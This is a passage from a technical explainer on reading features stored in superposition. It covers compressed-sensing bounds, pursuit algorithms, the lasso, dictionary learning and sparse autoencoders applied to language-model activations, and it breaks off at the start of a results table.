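The bound for reading by any method is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. With enough dimensions, a random dictionary D approximately preserves the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries, so the only such vector it maps to zero is the zero vector. Two different codes with at most k nonzero entries each differ by a nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries, so D can't map them to the same activation. Each activation therefore has only one code that sparse, and an algorithm called L1 minimisation can find it exactly.

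The logarithm comes from counting the ways to choose which 2k entries are nonzero. There are exp(2k·log(m/k)) of them, up to constants in the exponent. The chance that a random dictionary badly distorts any one choice falls exponentially with d, so d has to grow in proportion to k·log(m/k) to keep the chance of a bad distortion small across all the choices.

Garg and colleagues show that k²·log m dimensions are enough for inner products by using each feature direction as its own probe. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, the total error from k active features is at most k × ε/k = ε. Random directions have overlaps this small once d is about k²·log m/ε². The k is squared because overlaps shrink only as 1/√d, so halving them takes four times as many dimensions.

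The lower bound is harder to prove, because the proof has to rule out every possible choice of directions and probes. Probes can work well even when all the feature directions point almost the same way, so showing that some directions must overlap would not be enough. Garg and colleagues instead study an m-by-m table whose entry in row i, column j is the inner product of probe i with direction j. The diagonal entries must be close to one, and the others measure interference.

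This table is the matrix BD from the earlier argument against perfect linear reading, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries everywhere else must have a high rank. So if d is too small, at least one pair of features must interfere by more than ε/k.

One such pair would not ruin a reading, so the proof must show that many affect the same probe. Alon's theorem also applies to any group of about m/(4k) features, so every group of that size must contain an interfering pair. If we draw a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair, Turán's theorem from graph theory guarantees many lines, so some probe must receive interference above ε/k from at least 2k features. At least k of those shift the reading in the same direction, and an input that activates exactly those k gives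 an error larger than ε.

### What the next layer can read

A neuron in the next layer takes an inner product, so the stricter bounds apply to it. L1 minimisation could recover the code exactly from an activation even though no single neuron might be able to read a particular feature reliably on every input.

A neuron also has a bias and an activation function, but Garg and colleagues prove that these barely help when features are either present or absent and the activation function never reverses the order of its inputs. If such a neuron's output is positive exactly when a feature is present, its inner product must be higher for every input with the feature than for every input without it. A threshold on the inner product would therefore work equally well, and they show that the same lower bound applies to reading with a threshold, up to constant factors.

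This is consistent with the toy networks, where the ReLU made superposition possible, because Elhage and colleagues measured average squared error. The ReLU reduces that average by removing small errors in the readings of absent features, but it can't separate two inputs that have the same inner product. With d1 = 1 and d2 = −1, the ReLU works perfectly when only one feature is active, but no function can distinguish both features at strength 1 from neither.

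Several layers in sequence might do better, since they could correct their estimates step by step. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) suggests that language models could hold features packed too densely to be read with a single inner product, but whether they do is unknown.

A layer is also limited in what it can do with the features it reads. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer has only as many probes as neurons, so it can't extract exponentially many features one by one. Shi and colleagues describe a related result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about computing new features, such as whether two given features are both present. If a network has a fixed number of layers, each with d² weights of limited precision, its weights can hold only about d² bits. Specifying an arbitrary ordered list of m new features takes about m·log m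 bits. The network can therefore be set up to compute any such list only if m is at most about d²/log d, which is far smaller than the exponential number of features it could store.

### Typical inputs instead of worst cases

The k² in the bounds for inner products comes from the requirement that every combination of active features must work. Vompa's analysis, from September 2026, relaxes it. It starts with a fixed set of active features, draws the dictionary at random, and asks how often all m readings fall within the tolerance. If the activation contains no noise, the readings fail with probability at most δ when

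d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

For twenty active features out of a million, a tolerance of 0.25 and a failure probability of 1%, this gives about 12,200 dimensions. The explicit version of Garg and colleagues' upper bound, which holds for every combination at once, requires about 413,000. The difference comes from cancellation. In the worst case, k overlaps add up to k times the size of one, but with random signs they typically add up to only √k times. The required number of dimensions grows with the square of this total, so it scales with k instead of k².

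Vompa tested the prediction in simulations with up to 512 dimensions and 4,096 features, running 40,000 trials for each setting. When failures were rare, a bell-curve approximation to the interference closely predicted how often reading failed.

The guarantee does not cover every input once the dictionary is fixed. Some sets of features can still behave like the twenty that produced an error of 0.9. Such sets do no harm if they never occur in practice, but a network may have to handle unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July". The directions for Christmas and December may be similar, which helps the network when the two occur together as usual, but not when Christmas occurs with July.

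The analysis also assumes that feature directions are random and independent of how strongly the features are active. Training doesn't guarantee this, and Vompa describes the connection to how language models work as speculative. The result shows that the k² bound need not limit a network on most inputs, but we can't use the result to calculate a particular model's capacity.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar dependence on k for a harder task. It again used random dictionaries and random sparse inputs, but the layer had to detect every pair of features that are active together, with one neuron for each possible pair. A neuron that adds the readings of its two features gets about 2 if both are active and about 1 if only one is, so 1.5 is an obvious threshold. If log k is negligible compared with log m, the layer needs about 8k·log m dimensions to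 get every pair right with high probability using this threshold, and about 2k·log m using the best one.

The choice of bias can thus change the number of dimensions required by a factor of four, although it doesn't change how that number grows with k. The saving is smaller at more realistic sizes. For twenty active features out of a million, Li and colleagues' formulas give about 4,700 dimensions with a threshold of 1.5 and 3,200 with the best threshold. A layer of 10,000 dimensions would be large enough in either case, though checking every pair of features would take about 500 billion neurons.

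## Finding the best-matching combination

Suppose we know the dictionary D and have an activation x. We want the few directions that best account for x, so we look for the code z with at most k nonzero coefficients that minimizes the distance ‖x − Dz‖. In signal processing, this is called the sparse approximation problem.

The hard part is choosing which k directions to use. Once we have chosen them, ordinary least squares gives the best strength for each.

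### Why we can't check every combination

The largest dictionary that Peng and colleagues fitted has 131,072 directions, so there are about 3.2 × 10²³ ways to choose just five of them. A computer that tested a billion combinations per second would need about ten million years to test them all for one activation. For 128 directions, which is their limit, the number of combinations has 440 digits.

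Some search methods can rule out many combinations at once. In *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, Jokar and Pfetsch (2007) used one such method, branch-and-cut, to find the sparsest exact codes, but only for small problems.

No known method finds the best match quickly on every instance, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (Davis, Mallat and Zhang, 1994) describes the problem as NP-hard. This means that a fast algorithm for it would give us a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions we can check quickly. Whether P equals NP, meaning whether such algorithms exist, is an open question.

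We can see why sparse approximation is hard by rewriting a known puzzle as a case of it. Given 300 objects and a long list of groups of three, the puzzle is to decide whether some 100 of the groups contain every object exactly once. We represent each group as a direction with 300 entries, nonzero for its three objects and zero elsewhere, and let x be a vector of 300 ones. A combination of 100 directions can equal x only if their groups cover all 300 objects, which requires that no two groups overlap. An algorithm that always found the best sparse code would therefore solve the puzzle, which is NP-hard. The coefficients in the solution are all positive, so forbidding negative coefficients doesn't make the problem easier in general. *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* (Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, 2019) extends the hardness results to nonnegative codes.

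NP-hardness concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how long the best algorithm must take. The proof also lets the dictionary vary along with the signal x. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) points out that we usually decompose many signals with one fixed dictionary, and that good algorithms may exist for that dictionary even though none works for every dictionary.

### Choosing directions one at a time

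The cheapest method takes the top k inner products:

1. Compute the inner product of x with each of the m directions.
2. Keep the k largest in absolute value as coefficients, and set the rest to zero.

Computing the inner products takes md multiplications, or about 400 million for 131,072 directions in 3,072 dimensions. For x = (2.2, 1.6) and the directions d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), the inner products are 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6. With k = 2, we keep d1 and d3, the pair the network used, but the coefficients 2.2 and 2.6 count their overlap twice.

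Matching pursuit avoids this by subtracting each contribution before choosing the next direction. Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, introduced it for decomposing signals such as sound, although statisticians already had a version of it. The algorithm keeps track of the residual r, the part of x that the code doesn't yet explain:

1. Start with r = x and all coefficients at zero.
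2. Compute the inner product of r with every direction, and pick the direction for which it is largest in absolute value.
3. Add that inner product to the direction's coefficient.
4. Subtract the inner product times the direction from r.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of picks or when r is small enough.

Each pick takes about md multiplications. If we store a table of the inner products between all pairs of directions, we can update the readings with m multiplications, but for 131,072 directions the table has 17 billion entries.

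On our example, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Pick | Inner products of r with d1, d2, d3 | Contribution | New residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2, 1.6, 2.6 | 2.6 of d3 | (0.64, −0.48) |
| 2 | 0.64, −0.48, 0 | 0.64 of d1 | (0, −0.48) |
| 3 | 0, −0.48, −0.38 | −0.48 of d2 | (0, 0) |

The result reproduces x exactly, but it uses all three directions, one with a negative strength, whereas the network used only d1 and d3, with strengths 1 and 2. The first pick caused this error by giving d3 a coefficient of 2.6, of which 0.6 was due to d1. Matching pursuit can correct that coefficient only by picking d3 again.

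Even without d2 in the dictionary, it would never quite finish. It would alternate between d1 and d3, and after the first pick each step would leave a residual 0.6 times as long as the one before. The coefficients would approach 1 and 2 without reaching them. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, use a two-dimensional example like this to motivate their remedy, which is to refit all the chosen coefficients after every pick:

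1. Pick a direction as in matching pursuit, and add it to the chosen set.
2. Use least squares to find the coefficients of all the chosen directions that best reproduce x.
3. Set r to x minus this reconstruction, and repeat.

In our example, the algorithm again picks d3 first, with a coefficient of 2.6, and then d1. The refit changes the coefficients to 1 and 2, which makes the residual zero, so the algorithm stops. After each refit, the residual is perpendicular to every chosen direction, so orthogonal matching pursuit never picks the same direction twice and finishes within d picks.

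Blumensath and Davies (2008) estimate in *Gradient Pursuits* that the nth refit in d dimensions takes roughly 2dn multiplications when the algorithm stores and updates a factorisation of the chosen directions. For the 128th pick in 3,072 dimensions, that is about 0.8 million, compared with 400 million for the inner products. Whether refitting reduces the total computation depends on the signal. Pati and colleagues found that matching pursuit needed about twenty times as much computation as orthogonal matching pursuit on a signal made from three dictionary vectors, but on a more complicated signal orthogonal matching pursuit needed three to eight times as much as matching pursuit for the same accuracy.

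Refitting corrects the strengths but can't replace a badly chosen direction. Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and roughly (0.7, 0.7, 0.14), and the network adds the first two to get x = (1, 1, 0). The third direction lies roughly between the first two and has the largest inner product with x, 1.4 against 1 for each of the others. Orthogonal matching pursuit therefore picks it first, and after two picks the approximation is still about 0.2 away from x, although (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) together would match x exactly. A third pick adds the missing direction, and refitting then sets the strength of (0.7, 0.7, 0.14) to zero.

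Gradient pursuit, which Blumensath and Davies proposed, replaces the full refit with a single cheap adjustment:

1. Compute the inner products of r with all directions, pick the largest in absolute value, and add that direction to the chosen set if it isn't already there.
2. Let g contain the inner products for the chosen directions and zeros elsewhere. This is the gradient, which gives the combined change in the chosen coefficients that reduces the squared error fastest.
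3. Compute c = Dg and add ⟨r, c⟩/⟨c, c⟩ times g to the coefficients. This is the step length that reduces the error most.
4. Subtract the same multiple of c from r, and repeat.

Gradient pursuit adds at most one multiplication by the dictionary per step, so a step takes at most about 2md multiplications, and it doesn't need to store a factorisation. After two picks on our example, it has the same code as matching pursuit, because the inner product of r with d3 is zero at that point and there is nothing to adjust. The two methods differ at later steps, when gradient pursuit can adjust all the chosen coefficients together.

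Blumensath and Davies compared the algorithms on random dictionaries with 256 directions in 128 dimensions. For signals made from twelve directions, orthogonal matching pursuit needed twelve steps, gradient pursuit slightly more, and matching pursuit nearly a hundred. They also measured the largest number of directions a signal could contain for each algorithm to identify them all in 90% of trials. Matching pursuit identified fewer than 20, a refined gradient pursuit up to 28, and orthogonal matching pursuit more than either.

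### Minimising the sum of the coefficients

A different approach replaces the count of nonzero coefficients with a quantity that is easier to minimise. Basis pursuit considers only codes that reproduce x exactly, and Chen and Donoho, in *Basis pursuit*, choose the one with the smallest L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. It has two steps:

1. Require Dz = x.
2. Among the codes that satisfy this, use linear programming to minimise |z1| + |z2| + … + |zm|.

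Linear programming is a standard type of optimisation that can be solved efficiently. The amount of computation per step depends on the solver, and Tropp describes the methods available in 2004 as computationally intensive.

We can do the minimisation by hand for our example, where every exact code has the form (2.2 − 0.6t, 1.6 − 0.8t, t). As t rises from 0 to 2, the L1 norm is 3.8 − 0.4t, so it falls from 3.8 to 3.0. Beyond t = 2 the second coefficient is negative, and the norm is 0.6 + 1.2t, which rises to 5.0 when the first coefficient reaches zero. The minimum is at t = 2, so basis pursuit returns (1, 0, 2).

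This also shows why minimising the L1 norm tends to give sparse codes. As t varies, the norm changes at a constant rate until some coefficient passes through zero, so we can always find a minimum where a coefficient is zero. The sum of squares, which the pseudoinverse minimises, curves smoothly, so its minimum need not be at such a point. Here it was at t = 1.3, where all three directions were used.

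Real activations contain a remainder that no sparse code explains, so insisting on an exact match makes little sense for them. The lasso instead minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z1| + |z2| + … + |zm|)

where λ sets the price of each unit of coefficient. One way to solve it is iterative soft thresholding:

1. Start with all coefficients at zero.
2. Compute the residual r = x − Dz and its inner product with every direction.
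3. Add η times each inner product to the matching coefficient, where η is a small enough step size for the process to settle.
4. Move every coefficient towards zero by ηλ, and set to zero any that would cross it.
5. Return to step 2 until the code stops changing.

Each round takes about 2md multiplications, half for the reconstruction and half for the inner products. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the first round on our example gives (1.05, 0.75, 1.25). The coefficient of feature 2 then shrinks slowly and reaches zero in round 66, and the code settles at about (0.94, 0, 1.94). A variant called FISTA adds momentum to the updates to reduce the number of rounds.

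The lasso has found the right pair, but both strengths are about 0.06 too low because it penalizes large coefficients. Refitting the chosen pair by least squares restores the strengths to 1 and 2. Raising λ makes the code sparser. Only d3 remains once λ reaches 1.6, and the code is empty once λ reaches 2.6.

The table compares the methods on x = (2.2, 1.6), for which the network's own code was (1, 0, 2). Here n is the number of the current pick.

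| Method | Multiplications per step | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 inner products | md, once only | (2.2, 0, 2.6) |
| Matching pursuit, two picks | md | (0.64, 0, 2.6) |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, two picks | md + 2dn | (1, 0, 2) |
| Gradient pursuit, two picks | up to 2md | (0.64, 0, 2.6) |
| Basis pursuit | depends on the solver | (1, 0, 2) |
| Lasso with λ = 0.1, soft thresholding | 2md | (0.94, 0, 1.94) |

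Pursuit methods are slower in practice than their number of multiplications suggests, because they must finish each pick before starting the next, while a processor can compute a single set of inner products largely in parallel. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in two of its set-ups, a trained one-pass encoder processed activations about 1,800 and 11,000 times as fast as orthogonal matching pursuit.

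### Nonnegative codes

If a coefficient measures how strongly a text is about tennis, a negative value has no obvious meaning. Researchers who study language models therefore often require all coefficients to be zero or more. Each algorithm needs only a small change:

1. Top k and the pursuit methods pick the largest positive inner product, ignoring the sign-free size.
2. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits with nonnegative least squares.
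3. Gradient pursuit sets any coefficient that has become negative to zero after each step.
4. Basis pursuit and the lasso minimise the plain sum of the coefficients, and soft thresholding becomes a subtraction of ηλ followed by a ReLU.

The cost per step stays about the same, except that nonnegative least squares may need several ordinary fits.

In our example, nonnegative matching pursuit takes 2.6 of d3 and 0.64 of d1, then gets stuck. The residual is (0, −0.48), which has no positive inner product with any direction, and the algorithm cannot reduce the coefficient of d3, which is too large. Gradient pursuit can reduce it. Its third step lowers it from 2.6 to 2.22, its fourth raises the coefficient of d1 to 0.87, and further steps bring the coefficients of d3 and d1 ever closer to 2 and 1.

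In a 2024 Google DeepMind research update by Conmy, Nanda and colleagues, Lewis Smith used nonnegative gradient pursuit to decompose language-model activations. Smith chose it over orthogonal matching pursuit partly because its steps consist of matrix multiplications, which suit the chips that run neural networks.

### When there is only one sparse code

Orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimisation both recovered the network's code in our example, but they were lucky. As we saw earlier, any two of the three directions can reproduce x exactly:

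- 1 of d1 and 2 of d3, with an L1 norm of 3.0
- 2.2 of d1 and 1.6 of d2, with an L1 norm of 3.8
- −1.33 of d2 and 3.67 of d3, with an L1 norm of 5.0

Requiring nonnegative coefficients rules out the last pair but not the second. If the network had formed x from 2.2 of d1 and 1.6 of d2, the activation would be the same and both methods would still return 1 and 2. In two dimensions, two active features from this dictionary have no unique code, whatever the algorithm.

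Tropp's result is that every combination of k directions has a unique code of that size if and only if k is less than half the spark of the dictionary. The spark is the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with coefficients that aren't all zero, adds up to zero. Two codes with k nonzero coefficients differ in at most 2k places, so they can't give the same activation if 2k is less than the spark.

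Any two of our three directions are linearly independent, but all three together are dependent. The spark is therefore 3, and a code is guaranteed to be unique only if it has one active feature. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark of an overcomplete dictionary is at most d + 1. Guaranteeing a unique code with two active features requires a spark of at least 5, and so at least four dimensions.

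The spark is generally impractical to compute for a large dictionary, because it again involves searching through subsets. Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. Usually written μ, it is the largest absolute inner product between any two different directions in the dictionary, and it gives a lower bound on the spark. Suppose some combination of s directions adds up to zero. Take the direction with the largest coefficient and rewrite it as a sum of the other s − 1, each multiplied by a number no larger than one. Its inner product with itself is 1, but its inner product with that sum is at most (s − 1)μ. So s must be at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code with k active features is unique whenever

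k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

If μ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.5, so up to five active features have a unique code. To guarantee a unique code for twenty, every pair of directions in the dictionary must overlap by less than 0.026. In our example μ is 0.8 and the bound is 1.125, which again allows only one feature.

### When the algorithms find it

Uniqueness alone doesn't ensure that a fast algorithm will find the code. Tropp proved that the same bound is enough for both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit to recover every code exactly.

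To prove the bound above for orthogonal matching pursuit, suppose k features are active and the strongest has strength 1. Its inner product with x is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, since each of the other active features can reduce it by at most μ. An inactive feature's inner product with x is at most kμ. The algorithm therefore picks an active feature first if 1 − (k − 1)μ is greater than kμ, which rearranges to the bound. After the refit, the residual is still a combination of the same active directions, so the same argument applies to each later pick.

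No better guarantee is possible from μ alone. For example, four directions pointing from the centre of a tetrahedron to its corners have μ = 1/3, so the bound applies only when fewer than two features are active. With two active features, the combination is no longer unique, because the four directions add up to zero and d1 + d2 is therefore the same vector as −d3 − d4. Banning negative coefficients would rule out −d3 − d4 here and leave d1 + d2.

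For most dictionaries, though, the guarantee covers far fewer active features than can be recovered from typical signals. Among a million random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the largest overlap is typically about 0.07, which guarantees recovery of only seven active features. Blumensath and Davies tested dictionaries of 256 directions in 128 dimensions. At that size, μ can't be below 0.063, so the guarantee covers at most eight active features, but their refined gradient pursuit usually recovered 28.

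A single pair of near-duplicates makes μ large for the whole dictionary. If any two directions overlap by a third or more, the bound guarantees recovery of only one active feature, even if all the other directions are perpendicular. Tropp's cumulative coherence is less crude because it measures the largest total overlap between one direction and any k others. In one dictionary of fading signals with μ = 0.2, the ordinary bound guarantees recovery of only two active features, but cumulative coherence guarantees recovery of any finite number.

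A third condition, the restricted isometry property, concerns whole combinations of directions. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most 2k nonzero coefficients. This is the length-preserving property of random dictionaries that lies behind the k·log(m/k) dimensions Garg and colleagues quote for recovery by any method. Codes with k active features are unique if δ is less than one, and a standard result is that basis pursuit recovers all of them exactly if δ is below about 0.41. Coherence can't give such a good guarantee. The Welch bound keeps μ above about 1/√d in a dictionary much larger than its dimension, so the coherence bound never allows more than about √d/2 active features. The drawback of restricted isometry is that it is hard to check for a particular dictionary, so researchers mostly prove it for random ones.

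These exact guarantees assume that x is exactly sparse, but real activations almost never are. Tropp shows that for any activation, if k is at most 1/(3μ), the error of orthogonal matching pursuit after k picks is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest error possible with k features. For five picks, μ must be below 0.067, and the error can be up to 5.6 times the minimum.

In *Sparse Approximation is Provably Hard under Coherent Dictionaries*, Çivril (2017) argues that even a better algorithm probably couldn't cope with much more overlap in the worst case. For any fixed coherence, however small, there is some k for which no fast algorithm can guarantee an error within any factor of the best, unless P equals NP. A second theorem shows that for coherence that shrinks almost as fast as 1/k, no fast algorithm can guarantee an error within a constant factor of the best, unless there is a fast algorithm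 for Unique Games, a problem about satisfying as many constraints as possible. Çivril built special dictionaries for these proofs and stresses that the results don't apply to compressed sensing, so they don't show that the problem is hard for the dictionaries of neural networks.

### Competition between similar features

The guarantees depend on overlap because similar directions respond to the same part of an activation. The algorithms handle this overlap differently. Suppose a network has directions (1, 0, 0) for cats, (0.8, 0.6, 0) for kittens and (0, 0, 1) for questions, and a text is a question about an adult cat, giving x = (1, 0, 0.5). The inner products are 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Keeping the top two selects cats and kittens and misses questions. Matching pursuit also picks cats first, then subtracts the cat direction from x. The inner product for kittens drops to zero, so it picks questions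 next.

In general, the inner product of the residual with a direction di is

⟨r, di⟩ = ⟨x, di⟩ − z1⟨d1, di⟩ − z2⟨d2, di⟩ − … − zm⟨dm, di⟩

The first term is an independent readout, which depends only on the activation and di. The remaining terms subtract what the current code already explains, in proportion to each direction's overlap with di, so a feature has to account for something the others don't. The pursuit methods apply this correction after each pick, and iterative soft thresholding applies it to every feature in every round.

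With three independent directions in three dimensions, fixed probe vectors could also separate cats from kittens. In an overcomplete dictionary, no fixed set of probes can remove all the interference, because the right correction depends on which other features are active. *From Flat to Hierarchical*, a 2025 paper on building matching pursuit into a sparse autoencoder, explains that pursuit avoids this limit because the residual after the first pick is a nonlinear function of x, even though each step takes a linear reading of the residual.

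Competition helps most when the overlaps are concentrated in small groups of similar directions. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that matching pursuit can identify the active directions in such a dictionary even if μ is high, whereas single-step recovery is guaranteed only when μ is low.

The drawback is that the code can change abruptly. Inner products vary smoothly with the activation, but Tropp notes that the best sparse approximation doesn't. If an activation lies about midway between the directions for cats and kittens and we allow only one feature, a tiny change in the activation can switch the chosen feature. The best match may also differ from the combination the network uses. Smith recounts that Anthropic's researchers avoided more powerful sparse-coding methods when learning dictionaries because a network seems unlikely to run an iterative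 search itself, so such methods might find features that the network can't access.

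## Learning the dictionary from data

The pursuit algorithms need the dictionary D, which researchers have to infer from activations. The classic approach is to guess a dictionary, find codes that use it, use those codes to improve the dictionary, and repeat.

### Sparse coding of photographs

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied this idea to small patches of natural photographs. In their setting, x lists the brightness of each pixel in a patch, and each direction in the dictionary is a pattern of light and dark. They looked for the dictionary and codes that minimise, on average over many patches,

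‖x − Dz‖² + λ(S(z1) + S(z2) + … + S(zm))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for the coefficients, using a function S that makes a few large coefficients cheaper than many moderate ones. If S is the absolute value, this is essentially the lasso, except that D is now unknown as well. Each round of learning has three steps:

1. Hold D fixed, and find the code of each patch in a batch by minimising the objective.
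2. Hold the codes fixed, and compute each patch's residual r = x − Dz. Move each direction a small step along the average of its coefficient times r.
3. Rescale the directions. Otherwise they could grow while the coefficients shrank, which would lower the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

A two-dimensional example shows why the second step works. Suppose the true direction is (0.6, 0.8), our guess is (0.8, 0.6), and x contains the true direction at strength 2, so x = (1.2, 1.6). If we ignore the penalty, the best coefficient for our guess is 1.92, which leaves a residual of (−0.34, 0.45). Adding 0.1 × 1.92 times this residual to the guess and rescaling it to length one gives (0.73, 0.68). This reduces the angle between the guess and the true direction from 16 degrees to 10.

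The patterns learned from the photographs looked like short edges. Each occupied a small part of the patch, had a specific orientation and responded to detail at a particular scale. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to patterns with the same three properties, although the objective contains no information about edges or brains.

PCA does not give this result. In a companion paper, Olshausen and Field (1996) show that the principal components of 8-by-8-pixel patches do not form a full set of patterns resembling those of simple cells. Many of the components extend across the whole patch, so it takes many of them to describe an edge in one corner, which a few local patterns could describe.

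Olshausen and Field's follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), concentrates on overcomplete dictionaries. In such a dictionary, using one pattern can reduce the need for others that cover the same pixels, so a coefficient is no longer a purely linear function of the image. They suggested that this interaction might explain the mild nonlinearity of real simple cells.

Later algorithms update the dictionary differently. The method of optimal directions, which Engan, Aase and Husoy published in 1999, solves for all the directions at once by least squares. K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, uses a singular value decomposition to update one direction at a time, together with its coefficients. Finding the dictionary and the coefficients together remains a hard problem with many local solutions, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

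### Replacing the search with an encoder

Sparse coding solves a new minimisation problem for every input, which becomes expensive when there are billions of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids the search by learning a second set of weights that computes the code directly. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained at Anthropic, the encoder is

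z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

and the decoder is

x̂ = Dz + b

Each row of E is a probe vector, and D is the dictionary, as before. The bias b shifts the origin, so that the code only has to describe how an activation differs from a fixed vector. The bias c adjusts each reading before the ReLU, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Training adjusts E, D, b and c together to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z1 + z2 + … + zm)

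while keeping every direction in D at length one. The ReLU makes all the coefficients nonnegative, so their plain sum is the L1 norm.

| | Sparse coding with an L1 penalty | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Dz | Dz + b |
| Goal | Small squared error and small L1 norm | The same |
| Source of the code | A separate minimisation for each x | One formula with weights shared by all inputs |
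| What training adjusts | The dictionary and the codes of the training data | The dictionary, the encoder weights and the biases |
| Work for a new activation | About 2md multiplications per round, for many rounds | About md multiplications, once |

The autoencoder has almost the same decoder and goal as sparse coding, but it doesn't use the reconstruction error to revise its code for an input. Its encoder has the same form as the first round of nonnegative soft thresholding, though training can produce better weights for that single round.

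Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before settling on this one. They worried that an iterative search might find features the network can't access, and they wanted a method that could handle very large datasets. More training data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret.

They had also tried to avoid the problem by training language models without superposition, but this didn't give each neuron a single meaning. Their explanation uses a model with one on/off neuron and four equally common features, which appear one at a time and each predict a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts perfectly when the neuron is on and assigns equal probability to three tokens when it is off, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always assigns equal probability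 to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

### Early evidence from language models

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from this layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 in detail. They argued that a typical feature in it was interpretable, and that several features had specific effects on the model's output and did not correspond to any single neuron. The autoencoder had seen only activations during training, so the effects on the output were an independent check. But the researchers found no satisfactory single metric for judging whether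 an autoencoder had worked.

In 2023, researchers also tried to measure interpretability automatically, comparing a learned dictionary with PCA, ICA, random directions and individual neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model. GPT-4 read five text fragments in which a direction was strongly active and wrote an explanation, such as "the dollar sign symbol". GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict how active the direction was at each token of ten other fragments, five in which it was strongly active and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

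In a feed-forward layer, the learned directions scored higher than every alternative. The first 30 or so principal components were easy to interpret, but the remaining components and the ICA directions were no better than neurons. The learned directions had the advantage of a negative bias, which removed their weak activations. But a similar bias didn't noticeably help random directions, and the learned directions still scored higher than the alternatives without their bias.

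The results for the residual stream were more confusing. The learned directions scored no higher than single entries of the vector when the active and random fragments were pooled, but they beat all the alternatives when each kind of fragment was scored separately. For example, some entries stay high throughout a passage full of numbers. Mentioning numbers in the explanation is enough to distinguish this passage from a random one, which raises the pooled score, but it doesn't help predict how the entry's value differs between tokens within the passage.

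These scores support the learned directions as descriptions, but they aren't evidence of superposition, because the dictionary for the feed-forward layer had only as many directions as the layer had neurons (2,048). They also don't test whether activations are sparse sums. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) addressed that question in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* by asking how many features it takes to build a typical activation.

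Counting the nonzero coefficients turned out to be an unreliable measure of sparsity. If a code has five coefficients of 1 and a hundred of 0.001, the count is 105, although five coefficients make up nearly all of the sum. Deng and colleagues divided the sum of the coefficients by the largest one, which gives 5.1 in this example. Their preferred measure, the normalised loss, adds a penalty for whatever the code fails to reconstruct.

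They first tested the measure on artificial data. It came close to the true number of features for sums of up to about 20, and levelled off above that. It also clearly separated three sparse datasets from three that were not sparse sums. They then ran sparse coding, with a full search for each code, on the token tables of three families of small language models. In every model, the normalised loss was much lower than for Gaussian data. It rose with the number of dimensions, but more slowly.

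In four small BERT models, every layer looked sparse. Sparsity was highest in the token table, fell in the middle layers, and rose again in the last layers. This is good evidence that the activations have structure, but the estimated number of active features is meaningful only if the activations really are sparse sums. The test also weakens when there are far more features than dimensions, because the sums then start to look Gaussian.

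### Dictionaries for larger models

Dictionaries now cover every layer of much larger models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders for five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Some dictionaries at selected layers have about a million directions. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen team, 2026) covers seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. Its dictionaries have 16 to 64 times as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions, and allow 50 or 100 directions to be active at each token.

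The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained, which is the fractional reduction in squared error compared with reconstructing every activation as the mean. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) show that this score can be badly misleading. In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values at a few token positions, often the first. As a result, the first principal direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly.

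If w is the first direction's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction is

total = w × (fraction unexplained along that direction) + (1 − w) × (fraction unexplained elsewhere)

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the remaining share of the variance, 1 − w, is about 0.0011. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders left 33% of that share unexplained, which is only 0.04% of the total variance, so the reported score was 99.96%.

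They also measured dictionaries that other groups had released. The table gives the range over the layers and dictionary sizes they tested.

| Model | Active directions per token | Variance unexplained, total | Variance unexplained outside the first principal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
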